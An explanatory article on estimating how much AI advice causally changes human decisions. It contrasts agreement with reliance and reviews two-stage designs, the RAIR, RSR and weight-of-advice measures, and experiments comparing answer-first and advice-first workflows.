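# Estimating how much AI advice changes human decisions without first asking for an unaided answer

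## Why agreement with an AI is not evidence of reliance on it

AI advice is a recommendation, prediction or risk score that a computer system produces and a person sees before making a final decision. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a score for the risk of a new offence. A radiologist may read a scan on which software has outlined a suspected tumour, and a loan officer may get a forecast of default. Because the person makes the final decision in each case, the advice does good or harm mainly by changing that decision.

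When a person's decision matches an AI's advice, the person may have taken the advice or may have reached the same answer independently, and the match alone can't show which (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022, *AI-Assisted Decision-making*). A surgeon who spots an obvious fracture unaided will agree with software that marks the same fracture, but hasn't relied on it. Court and hospital records often contain both the advice and the final decision, so researchers can count how often the two match, and they have often treated that count as a measure of reliance. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) says that when a user follows the advice "we can infer that the user relies on that advice". That inference fails whenever the user would have given the same answer alone.

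### Unaided and assisted decisions

For one person and one case, let A be the AI advice. The unaided decision, D(0), is what the person would decide without seeing the advice, and the assisted decision, D(1), is what they would decide after seeing it. Statisticians who study cause and effect call D(0) and D(1) potential outcomes, and only one of them happens. Once a radiologist has read the scan with the software's outline on it, we can record D(1) but can no longer observe D(0). Hiding the outline and asking again a minute later would not recover D(0), because the radiologist remembers where the outline was.

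A person agrees with the AI when their decision with advice, D(1), matches its recommendation, A, whatever the reason. They rely on the AI when D(1) = A but their decision without advice, D(0), would have been different, so the advice caused them to decide as it recommended. On a yes-or-no question, there are four possible pairs of D(0) and D(1).

| Without the advice | With the advice | What the advice did |
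|---|---|---|
| D(0) = A | D(1) = A | Left the decision as it was (agreement, no reliance) |
| D(0) ≠ A | D(1) = A | Brought the person over (reliance) |
| D(0) = A | D(1) ≠ A | Drove the person away from a shared answer |
| D(0) ≠ A | D(1) ≠ A | Failed to move the person |

An agreement rate is the sum of the top two rows. An override, a final decision that differs from the advice, could belong to either of the bottom two.

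This definition covers the advice's effect on the decision, not the mental process behind it, so it excludes some of what people ordinarily call reliance. Suppose a tired doctor copies the AI's diagnosis without opening the scan, and would have reached the same diagnosis by looking. In everyday speech she relied on the AI completely, but under this definition she did not, because her decision would have been the same without it. The definition also leaves out any confidence or speed a person may gain from advice that confirms their view. It does capture the decisions that the AI changed, which are what a hospital or court most needs to count.

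AI advice can change what would have been a wrong decision into a right one (a corrected error) or do the reverse (an induced error). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, see an ethical difference between a wrong decision caused by AI advice and one the person would have made anyway. The two look identical in a file that holds only the advice and the outcome.

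### How much agreement arises without any influence

Two parties who have never heard of each other will often agree if both are good at the task. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so they agree 82% of the time. If their accuracies are p and q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

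Assuming that a radiologist and the software err independently is a strong assumption, because a blurred scan is hard for both, and shared difficulty raises agreement. On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are each right 90% of the time would agree on every case if they made exactly the same errors, and on 80% of cases if they never erred together. Any agreement rate from 80% to 100% is therefore compatible with no influence. The more accurate the two parties are, the higher this minimum is and the less room there is for reliance to raise agreement.

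*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports clinical data that fit this arithmetic closely. Twelve radiologists diagnosed 120 knee MRI scans, giving one answer alone and a final answer after seeing a simulated AI's verdict. The AI was right on 80% of scans, and the radiologists' initial answers were right on 79%. Independent parties with those accuracies would agree on about 67% of scans, and the final agreement rate was 71%. The radiologists changed only 6% of their diagnoses, about half towards the AI and half away from it, so the AI's advice left the agreement rate roughly unchanged.

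The same researchers had seven orthopaedists look for spinal fractures on 12 X-ray images, and the final agreement rate was 72%. This time the readers changed 24% of their answers. They switched to the AI's answer in 19% of decisions and away from it in 5%, so agreement before the advice must have been near 58%. Campagner and colleagues measure this effect with an influence index, which is the chance-adjusted agreement between final decisions and the AI minus the chance-adjusted agreement between first decisions and the AI. The index was 0.00 for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays, though the second figure is rough because seven readers and 12 images make only 84 decisions. An administrator who saw only the final decisions would find agreement rates of 71% and 72% and have no reason to suspect that the two groups had responded so differently to the advice.

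### A thousand decisions

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the AI is right on 800 and wrong on 200. Without its advice, people are right on 600 of the 800 and 140 of the 200. With the advice, they are right on 680 of the 800 and 110 of the 200.

| | AI right (800) | AI wrong (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 600 | 140 | 740 |
| Right assisted | 680 | 110 | 790 |
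| Same answer as the AI, unaided | 600 | 60 | 660 |
| Same answer as the AI, assisted | 680 | 90 | 770 |

A person agrees with the AI by answering correctly when it is right and incorrectly when it is wrong, so in the second column the 140 right answers disagree with the AI and the other 60 agree. Agreement is therefore 66% before anyone has seen the advice and 77% afterwards.

The advice raised agreement by 11 points, to 77%. A hospital that logged only assisted decisions would see just the 77% and might conclude that its staff follow the AI three times out of four. Published figures also include both kinds of measurement. Radiologists' 84% agreement with AI-flagged scans is a total level of agreement, whereas the 5.6-point rise in a judge's agreement when the risk score was shown is the change that the advice made.

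Even the 11 points are a net figure. Agreement rose by 80 decisions where the AI was right and by 30 where it was wrong, but each increase could be the number of decisions that switched to the AI's advice minus a smaller number that switched away from it. Counting the individual decisions that changed would require both D(0) and D(1) for the same person and case.

### The two-stage design and its measures

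The usual way to get both D(0) and D(1) is a two-stage design, in which the person answers, sees the advice, and then keeps or revises the answer. The first answer stands in for D(0), and the final one is D(1). Psychologists developed this design to study advice between people and call it the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is the person who has to decide.

Schemmer and colleagues built the two standard measures on this design. On a yes-or-no question the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice coincide, on the ground that if all three steps give the same answer nobody can tell objectively whether the person leaned on the AI or on their own judgement. The other four go into two ratios:

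- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases with a wrong first answer, right advice and a right final answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases with a right first answer, wrong advice and a right final answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who took advice exactly when it helped would score 1 on each. If the first answer is what the person would have decided unaided, RAIR equals the correction rate, the share of correctable errors that the advice corrects. One minus RSR is then the induced-error rate, the share of right answers exposed to wrong advice that the advice makes wrong. In the thousand decisions above, RAIR's denominator is the 200 cases where the AI is right and the unaided person wrong, and RSR's is the 140 where the reverse holds, but the numerators cannot be calculated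 from the totals.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on eight and wrong on eight. Among participants who got the advice alone, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. The researchers take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this seems generous, because people switched from a right answer to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched from a wrong answer to right advice (30%). A group that switched on a little under a third of its disagreements, with no idea which advice was good, would produce almost the same numbers. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its classification, RAIR rose to 39% while RSR fell only slightly, to 69%. This is better evidence that people could to some extent tell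 right advice from wrong, though the rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05).

In the bare-advice group, people switched both from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong, and these switches nearly cancelled out. Accuracy went only from 55.5% to 53.9%, so final accuracy alone would suggest that the advice did nothing.

Other researchers have used the formulas. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies them to another review-judging task, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) applies them to 46 people telling colds, influenza and dengue apart. After enough rounds with the AI, its patterns might influence the answers people give before seeing the next piece of advice, so first answers late in a session may not be fully unaided. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues therefore added the trial number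 to their analysis.

For numerical judgements, the equivalent measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate divided by how far the advice was from that estimate. Someone who first puts a risk at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 55% has a weight of advice of one half.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Ten experiments reported RAIR, nine reported RSR, and eight reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the AI. These counts overstate how common the two-stage measures are in the field, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, so the measures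 have rarely been tested on the professionals whose reliance matters most.

### What acceptance and override rates leave out

Many studies still report only how often people accept or override advice. Reporting separate rates for right and wrong advice is better, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts any match with wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong before seeing the advice. The AI is wrong in 200 of the thousand decisions, and people give its answer in 90 of them, so this rule puts over-reliance at 45%. But people give the AI's wrong answer in 60 of those cases even without seeing it.

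Rules of thumb based on acceptance have the same problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) mentions that reliance may count as excessive when acceptance exceeds the system's accuracy, or when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The thousand decisions pass both tests, since acceptance is 77% against an accuracy of 80%, and people accept 45% of wrong advice against 85% of right advice. Yet the advice has raised their error rate from 30% to 45% on the cases the AI gets wrong. The same paper gives another criterion, which compares how often people who would have been right alone accept wrong advice with how often people who would have been wrong alone accept right advice. This criterion does address influence, but it requires the unaided decisions.

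Override rates have the same defect in reverse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them. If explanations are assigned at random, comparing these rates is a sound test of whether explanations change overriding, and here they made no detectable difference. But neither rate shows how often the AI changed a decision. In the roughly 60% of trials without an override, the AI may have misled most participants, or most may have been about to make the same mistake anyway, and a designer would want to respond very differently to those two situations.

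Correlations with agreement are open to a similar doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats agreement as behavioural reliance and finds that it rises with people's stated willingness to rely on the system (r = 0.425). Willing people may follow more advice, but people whose own answers tend to match the AI's will also score high on agreement, and they have good reason to think well of a system that keeps confirming those answers.

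Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe the accept-or-reject measure as an approximation in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They point to the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the advice. Calculating this fraction requires the person's answer before seeing the advice, which people seldom give in everyday practice. Tejeda and colleagues note that many real applications show the recommendation together with the case because this simplifies the work and saves time.

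## Stating exactly which effect is to be estimated

A hospital that wants to know how much its clinicians rely on an AI may be asking how many mistakes the advice prevents, how many it causes, or what would happen if the hospital switched the system off. The answers can differ even when they come from the same decisions, and a study design that can estimate one may be useless for another. Researchers therefore need to define the quantity they want to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, before they choose a method.

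### The four response types

On any one case, a person would be right or wrong without the advice and right or wrong with it. Each of the four combinations is a response type. Nobody can observe a response type directly, but a hypothetical example can simply stipulate them. Suppose the thousand decisions introduced earlier split like this:

| Unaided, then assisted | AI right (800) | AI wrong (200) | All (1,000) |
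|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 590 | 105 | 695 |
| Wrong, right (corrected error) | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Right, wrong (induced error) | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong, wrong | 110 | 55 | 165 |

The advice corrects 90 of the 200 errors it could correct, so the correction rate is 45%. Wrong advice turns 35 of the 140 right answers exposed to it into errors, so the induced-error rate is 25%. A two-stage study whose first answers exactly matched what people would have answered unaided would report a RAIR of 45% and an RSR of 75%.

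Accuracy rises by 5 points, from 740 right decisions out of 1,000 to 790. The advice moved 125 decisions toward the AI's answer (90 became right and 35 became wrong) and 15 away from it (5 became right and 10 became wrong). A system that corrected 50 errors and caused none would produce the same 5-point gain, but the difference would matter to the patients affected by the 45 errors induced here.

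RAIR and RSR leave out the 15 moves away from the AI. In ten of these, the person would have been right, saw right advice and ended up wrong, perhaps out of distrust. In the other five, the person would have made the AI's mistake but dropped it on seeing the advice, perhaps because it prompted a second look. A rival scheme that Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view counts these groups as "detrimental" and "beneficial" under-reliance, respectively. But it also labels the 90 corrections "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers use over-reliance to mean following wrong advice. Because the term is used in different ways, it is safer to report the counts than the labels.

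Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sort decisions by agreement with the AI instead of correctness. In their terms, the example has 645 always-aligned decisions, 215 never-aligned, 125 yielding (the advice brings the person into agreement with the AI) and 15 contrarian. They propose estimating the effect of advice among the yielding decisions alone. In the example, advice made 90 of these 125 decisions right and 35 wrong, a net gain of 55, or 44 percentage points. If there were no contrarian decisions, this effect would equal the accuracy gain divided by the agreement gain. In the example that ratio is 5 ÷ 11, or 45 points, which is close to 44 because few decisions are contrarian.

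### Access to advice and the content of advice

So far we have compared having the advice with not having it, which gives the effect of access. A defence lawyer might care more about the effect of content, meaning whether the judge would have released this defendant if the same system had given a low score instead of a high one. Researchers can estimate the effect of access by hiding the score from some judges, but to estimate the effect of content they have to vary the score itself.

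McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, set out both kinds of effect in one model. For a yes-or-no decision, they consider what a person would do if the system recommended no, gave no recommendation, or recommended yes. That makes eight possible patterns, in four groups:

- Ignore: the decision is the same whatever the system does.
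- Comply: the person adopts either recommendation.
- Defy: the person does the opposite of either recommendation.
- Change: any recommendation, yes or no, flips the decision the person would make without one.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume a monotonic response, meaning that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended answer. This rules out defying and changing. The remaining cases differ in the decision a person makes without a recommendation and in whether the person complies with one. Someone can comply without relying on the recommendation, such as a manager who is advised to hire an applicant and would have done so anyway.

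They also separate the decision a person makes when an installed system gives no advice from the decision they would make with no system at all. A radiologist who knows that the software marks suspicious scans may treat an unmarked scan as cleared. Unmarked scans from a hospital that uses the software are therefore a poor source of unaided decisions.

Their online experiment shows both access and content effects. The 1,083 participants each made hiring decisions about 25 hypothetical applicants. Participants knew the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithms used only the applicant's personality type. Without an algorithm, participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With an algorithm built to be as accurate as possible on its own, they reached 76.2%, so access to it added 6.7 points. Another algorithm gave different advice on just one of the five personality types, because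 its design left out the engineering applicants, whom participants already knew to be good. With that algorithm and its explanation, participants reached 81.6%. They also overrode its advice more often (25.6% of the time, against 19.7%), so choosing the system with fewer overrides would have led to worse decisions.

### Unaided now, or never exposed

Once people have used a system for a while, "unaided" becomes ambiguous. A clinician who has never seen the software and one who has used it for a year but finds it switched off today are both deciding without advice, and they may decide differently. Wang and Baiocchi define separate effects to deal with this:

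- The global effect compares people who have had advice on every case with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect comes from seeing advice for the first time.
- The habituation effect comes from having had it on all the earlier cases too. Added to the immediate effect, it gives the global effect.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. A negative value means that using the AI has eroded their own ability.

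Suppose clinicians who have never used the software are right on 74% of cases, regular users on 79%, and regular users whose software is down on 70%. Accuracy with the advice is then 5 points higher than if clinicians had never had it, and 9 points higher than if they had it and lost it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the first estimate, while one planning for an outage needs the second. Few trials can provide both. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 examined whether the effect changes with repeated exposure or lingers after the advice stops.

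### More than two answers

With three or more options, a person can switch from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a patient has dengue, but the doctor thinks it is a cold and switches to influenza when the AI suggests it. This is reliance because the advice changed the decision, but accuracy is unaffected. von Felten and colleagues used RAIR and RSR on a task with these three diseases, but neither ratio counts such a case, since RAIR covers only cases where the advice is right and RSR only those where the first answer is right.

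Whether switching from one wrong answer to another matters depends on how bad each error is. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) treats all wrong options as equally wrong on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, so following wrong advice always counts as over-reliance. On a task that gives partial credit, wrong advice can improve a worse answer. In triage, for example, sending a patient to the wrong ward is better than sending them home, so researchers would have to score each option before they could tell whether the advice helped.

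### Numerical estimates

The weight of advice is (F − I) ÷ (A − I), where I is a person's first estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. It cannot be calculated without the first estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final estimate is close to the model's may have revised it a lot or not at all.

The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If someone starts at 40, sees 42 and settles on 45, their weight of advice is 2.5. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) computes its version of the ratio only for rounds where the gap between the advice and the first estimate is at least five units, and it forces the values into the range from 0 to 1.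 Its main estimate instead fits one weight to all rounds by least squares. This is equivalent to averaging the individual weights in proportion to the squared gap, and the result can differ a good deal from the plain average. With a weight of 0.8 on a gap of 10 and 0.2 on a gap of 30, the plain average is 0.5 and the fitted weight is 0.26.

More flexible regressions let the weight vary by person and by item. Rebholz (2023) models the final estimate as wA + (1 − w)I plus error, where w depends on factors such as expertise and the source of the advice. In a reanalysis of earlier data, experts gave advice less weight than lay people did, and only lay people favoured an algorithm's advice over a human's. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, suggest the same approach for anchoring and hindsight bias. Good first estimates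 and good advice are correlated, so a regression that gives each its own coefficient may not separate their effects reliably.

These regressions still use a first estimate, but an experimenter who controls the advice can do without one. Suppose half of a group of doctors, chosen at random, are advised that a patient's risk is 30%, and the other half that it is 70%. Their unaided estimates would have been the same on average, so any difference between the groups' final estimates comes from the advice. If the final estimates average 42% and 58%, a 40-point difference in advice produced a 16-point difference in judgement, and the average weight on the advice is 0.4. The calculation assumes that people don't discount advice more when it is far from their own view. It also measures only the effect of the advice's content, and doesn't show what the doctors would have estimated with no advice.

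### Averages and single decisions

A correction rate of 45% could mean that each clinician accepts a little under half of the corrections offered, or that some clinicians accept all of them and the rest accept none. The average also depends on whether each decision or each clinician counts equally. Suppose the advice corrects 72 of one radiologist's 180 correctable errors (40%) and 18 of a colleague's 20 (90%). The rate across decisions is 90 in 200, or 45%, but the average of the two radiologists' rates is 65%. Someone predicting the number of errors in a department would want the 45%, and someone studying how a typical radiologist responds would want the 65%.

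Claims about a single decision are even harder to support. Among the thousand decisions, 90 errors match wrong advice, and the advice caused 35 of them. If one of these 90 errors harms a patient, there is a 39% chance that the advice caused the error, provided nothing else is known about the case. More data on that clinician could refine the estimate, but the clinician's unaided decision on that case would remain unobserved.

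### Reliance as a choice between two recommendations

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition leads to contradictions, and there is an example in the thousand decisions. People with the advice are right 79% of the time and the AI alone is right 80% of the time, which suggests that people rely on it too little. Yet they accept 45% of its wrong advice and reject only 15% of its right advice, which seems to show that they rely on it too much.

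Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. In the example, people disagree with the AI in 340 cases and adopt its answer in 125 of them, so their reliance level is 37%. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. People under-rely on the AI if they follow it less often than this and over-rely if they follow it more often. Using payoffs lets a missed cancer count for more than a false alarm.

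The framework then splits the shortfall in performance into two losses, using four quantities:

- R₀, the baseline, is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's payoff.
- Rₘ is the ideal decision-maker's payoff when held to the reliance level that people actually showed.
- B is the payoff people actually achieved.

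Reliance loss, (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀), measures the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), measures the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

In the example, let each right decision be worth one point, and suppose that a close enough look at any case would reveal who is right. The ideal decision-maker then fails only on the 60 cases where both are wrong, so R is 940, while R₀ is 800. The ideal reliance level is 200 in 340, or 59%, so people under-rely at 37%. An ideal decision-maker limited to 125 adoptions would adopt only right advice and score 865. People scored 790. They lost 75 points by following the AI too seldom and another 75 mainly by following it on the wrong cases. Each loss is 54% of the 140-point difference between R and R₀. The losses add up to more than 100% because people scored below R₀.

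Real cases seldom reveal so much, so the benchmark is hard to estimate. When every case is a different text, computing the benchmark from the data amounts to assuming that each outcome could be known in advance, which makes the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues also computed a lower version by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions did not change.

The split can change what a designer should fix. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help in their experiment on LSAT questions because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often but lost little by it. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering their general trust in the AI would have helped little. In another experiment, on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that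 even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their input, so no explanation could have made the pair much better than the AI alone.

The framework covers choices between two recommendations. Guo and colleagues leave continuous estimates to future work, since people making them often settle on a value between the two. The framework assumes that people form their own view and consult the AI before deciding. Its most demanding assumption is that the researcher has a prediction that each person made before seeing the advice.

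## Deciding whether to ask people for a first answer

The two-stage design asks people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, which may change how they use the advice. They may defend their first answer, have thought harder about the case, or treat the advice as a second opinion that needs only a glance. A reliance rate from a two-stage study therefore describes people who answer first, and it may be wrong for a clinic where the software shows its advice from the start.

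### What a first answer shows

A researcher who records both a first and a final answer can count each switch and see its direction. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had one group of doctors work through diagnostic cases alone, consult a customised version of GPT-4, and then keep or revise their answers. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

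First answers can also help explain who switches. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point on the five-point confidence scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded confidence with both the first and final answers, so researchers could also see when someone kept an answer but became more confident in it.

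Researchers can also pool people's independent answers with the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of such pooling, reanalysed an earlier experiment on predicting rearrest, using only the participants who had answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams, calls the two-stage design "essential" for "isolating the causal effect of the AI on human decisions". The claim is fair for teams that always confer before they see the AI's guesses. Applying the result to people who see the advice from the start also requires assuming that the first answer equals the unaided decision, D(0), and that the revised answer equals the assisted decision, D(1).

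### How asking could distort either answer

People who expect a second chance may put less effort into their first answer. In the rearrest experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, paid participants who answered twice a bonus only for their revised predictions, but didn't tell them so, to keep them working equally hard on both. Comparing first answers with those of a separate unaided group tests directly whether they differ. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) included such a group in *Thinking Twice*, an experiment with two brain-teasers. The unaided group got 33% of answers right, while people who knew help was coming got 38% right on their first try. That is reassuring, but groups of 50 and 39 people are too small to rule out a gap of 10 points or more.

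The bigger worry is that asking for a first answer may change the revised one. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of veterinary radiologists, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues list several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including sunk costs and a preference for evidence that confirms their existing view. Late advice also makes people reopen a finished task, much as an interruption does. On the other hand, a first attempt may make people think analytically and notice where the advice conflicts with their own reasoning. This should mainly reduce reliance on wrong advice, whereas commitment to a first answer should reduce it for all advice.

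A record of changed answers may also embarrass people. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and gave a final answer. When an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they accepted about 14% fewer of its recommendations. Hospital staff might also accept fewer recommendations if a supervisor could look up every diagnosis they changed.

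A person's first answer can also change a chatbot's advice. Doctors in Everett's study pasted their answers into the system, which had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answer. Some of the agreement in the answer-first group therefore came from the AI moving towards the doctor. Researchers can prevent this by generating the advice before the person answers.

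### Experiments that compare the two workflows

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 24 veterinary radiologists, and 19 completed the study. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings on each one as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's advice together with the X-ray, while eight made provisional diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's advice. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the group that saw the advice at once and on 89% in the group that answered first. The gap was larger on findings the AI marked as present, where the group that saw the advice at once agreed on 71% and the group that answered first agreed on 65%. The overall gap was smaller because the AI marked most findings as absent and radiologists in both groups usually agreed.

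The answer-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, 65 towards the AI and 5 away from it. These changes raised its agreement with the AI by 0.6 percentage points, so a two-stage study alone would suggest that the AI had hardly any influence. If the other group would have agreed with the AI as often unaided as the answer-first group did, seeing the advice at once raised its agreement by about 2.6 points, more than four times as much. That multiple is very rough because the groups were small and the percentages were rounded.

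The same data can be used to estimate the AI's influence without relying on first answers. The software flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and findings just above and just below that threshold should be similar. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a flag raised the chance of a radiologist marking the finding by 24 percentage points when the advice was visible from the start, and by 11 points when it appeared only after a first answer. Radiologists also saw the confidence score, so these estimates cover only the effect of the flag, but they also suggest that asking for a first answer weakened the AI's influence.

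In the rearrest experiment, by contrast, participants who answered first ended up closer to the algorithm's estimates. The 531 participants, recruited online, predicted whether offenders would be rearrested within three years. For 25 offenders, 260 participants saw the algorithm's risk estimate at once and the other 271 answered first. The first answers were on average 18.8 points from the algorithm's estimate and the revised answers 13.3 points, compared with 16.1 points for participants who saw the estimate at once. Those who answered first also reported revising their risk estimates more often, in 59% of cases against 36%. Being asked for a second number may itself have prompted people to change their answers, though the experiment can't show this.

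The two groups' yes-or-no predictions disagreed with the algorithm equally often (34.6% of the time), and their accuracy was almost the same (57.4% with the advice at once and 57.6% after a first answer). Participants saw only the risk estimate, not a yes-or-no recommendation, and many predicted a rearrest even when they put its probability below 50%. A change in the estimate therefore often left the prediction unchanged. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen (2019) found that people who answered first made somewhat more accurate risk estimates.

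Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether making people think before accepting advice reduces over-reliance. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. When the AI was wrong, participants in these three slower designs followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 64% and 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy substantially in the slower designs.

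These figures combine all three designs, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but a comparison of small groups can easily miss a real difference.

More recent experiments also have conflicting results. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US doctors, in small sessions, to consult the AI from the start or after answering. The 27 doctors who used it from the start scored 85% on average, and the 43 who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% on their first answers. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference. Part of this difference may come from the chatbot's tendency to echo doctors who had already answered.

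In the brain-teaser experiment, by contrast, asking first made the advice more useful. Participants could click on prepared questions to ChatGPT, whose answers were always right. Those with immediate access got 49% right, and those who could try the puzzle first got 67%. Participants could skip the first attempt, but almost none did. People who answered first also used about twice as many prompts (1.33 on average, against 0.63), so they may have done better because they saw more advice, rather than because they accepted it more readily.

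The table compares the effect of advice in each workflow. For people who answered first, the effect is the change from their first answer to their second. For people who saw the advice at once, it is the difference between their answers and an unaided baseline. That baseline is the other group's first answers in the X-ray, rearrest and diagnosis studies, and a separate unaided group's answers in the puzzle study. In the meal study, though, both effects are differences from the group with no AI.

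| Study | What changed | Answered first | Saw advice at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays | Agreement with the AI | +0.6 points | about +2.6 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues, rearrest | Distance from the algorithm's risk estimate | −5.5 points | −2.7 points |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | Score | +6.8 points | +9.9 points |
| Hussein Keke and colleagues, puzzles | Accuracy (AI always right) | +28 points | +16 points |
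| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −22 points (three slower designs) | −41 points |

Asking for a first answer made the measured effect smaller in three of these studies and larger in two, so no standard correction can turn a two-stage result into an estimate for people who see the advice immediately. The studies differ in too many ways to say why the direction varied. For example, the radiologists were experts who had to reopen a long list of findings, while the puzzle-solvers were lay people working on questions chosen because the intuitive answer is wrong.

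### Right advice and wrong advice

Few of these experiments report results separately for right and wrong advice. In the X-ray study, Fogliato and colleagues did so for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the right answers are most reliable there. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its advice at once were right 96% of the time, against 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its advice at once were right 62% of the time, against 66% for those who answered first. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

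The meal study has a similar pattern with a bigger gap. Asking people to answer first, wait or click raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was almost the same (57%, against 56% for people who saw the suggestion at once). Accuracy must therefore have fallen when the AI was right. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the reported averages imply roughly 67% accuracy on those questions, against 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

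If asking first has this effect, a two-stage study will understate how many errors advice corrects and how many it induces among people who see it at once, so RAIR would be too low and RSR too high. The puzzle study contradicts the prediction about corrected errors, because people who answered first gained more from right advice. It included no wrong advice, so it can't test the prediction about induced errors. The rearrest and diagnosis studies don't report results separately for right and wrong advice.

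### Where a first answer is unavailable

Past records usually contain only the final decision. A hospital can't go back and ask its radiologists what they thought before they saw the software's outline, and a radiologist who rereads the scan years later may have different skills or remember the case. To study past reliance on the software, researchers need other information, such as decisions made before it arrived or cases where it gave no advice.

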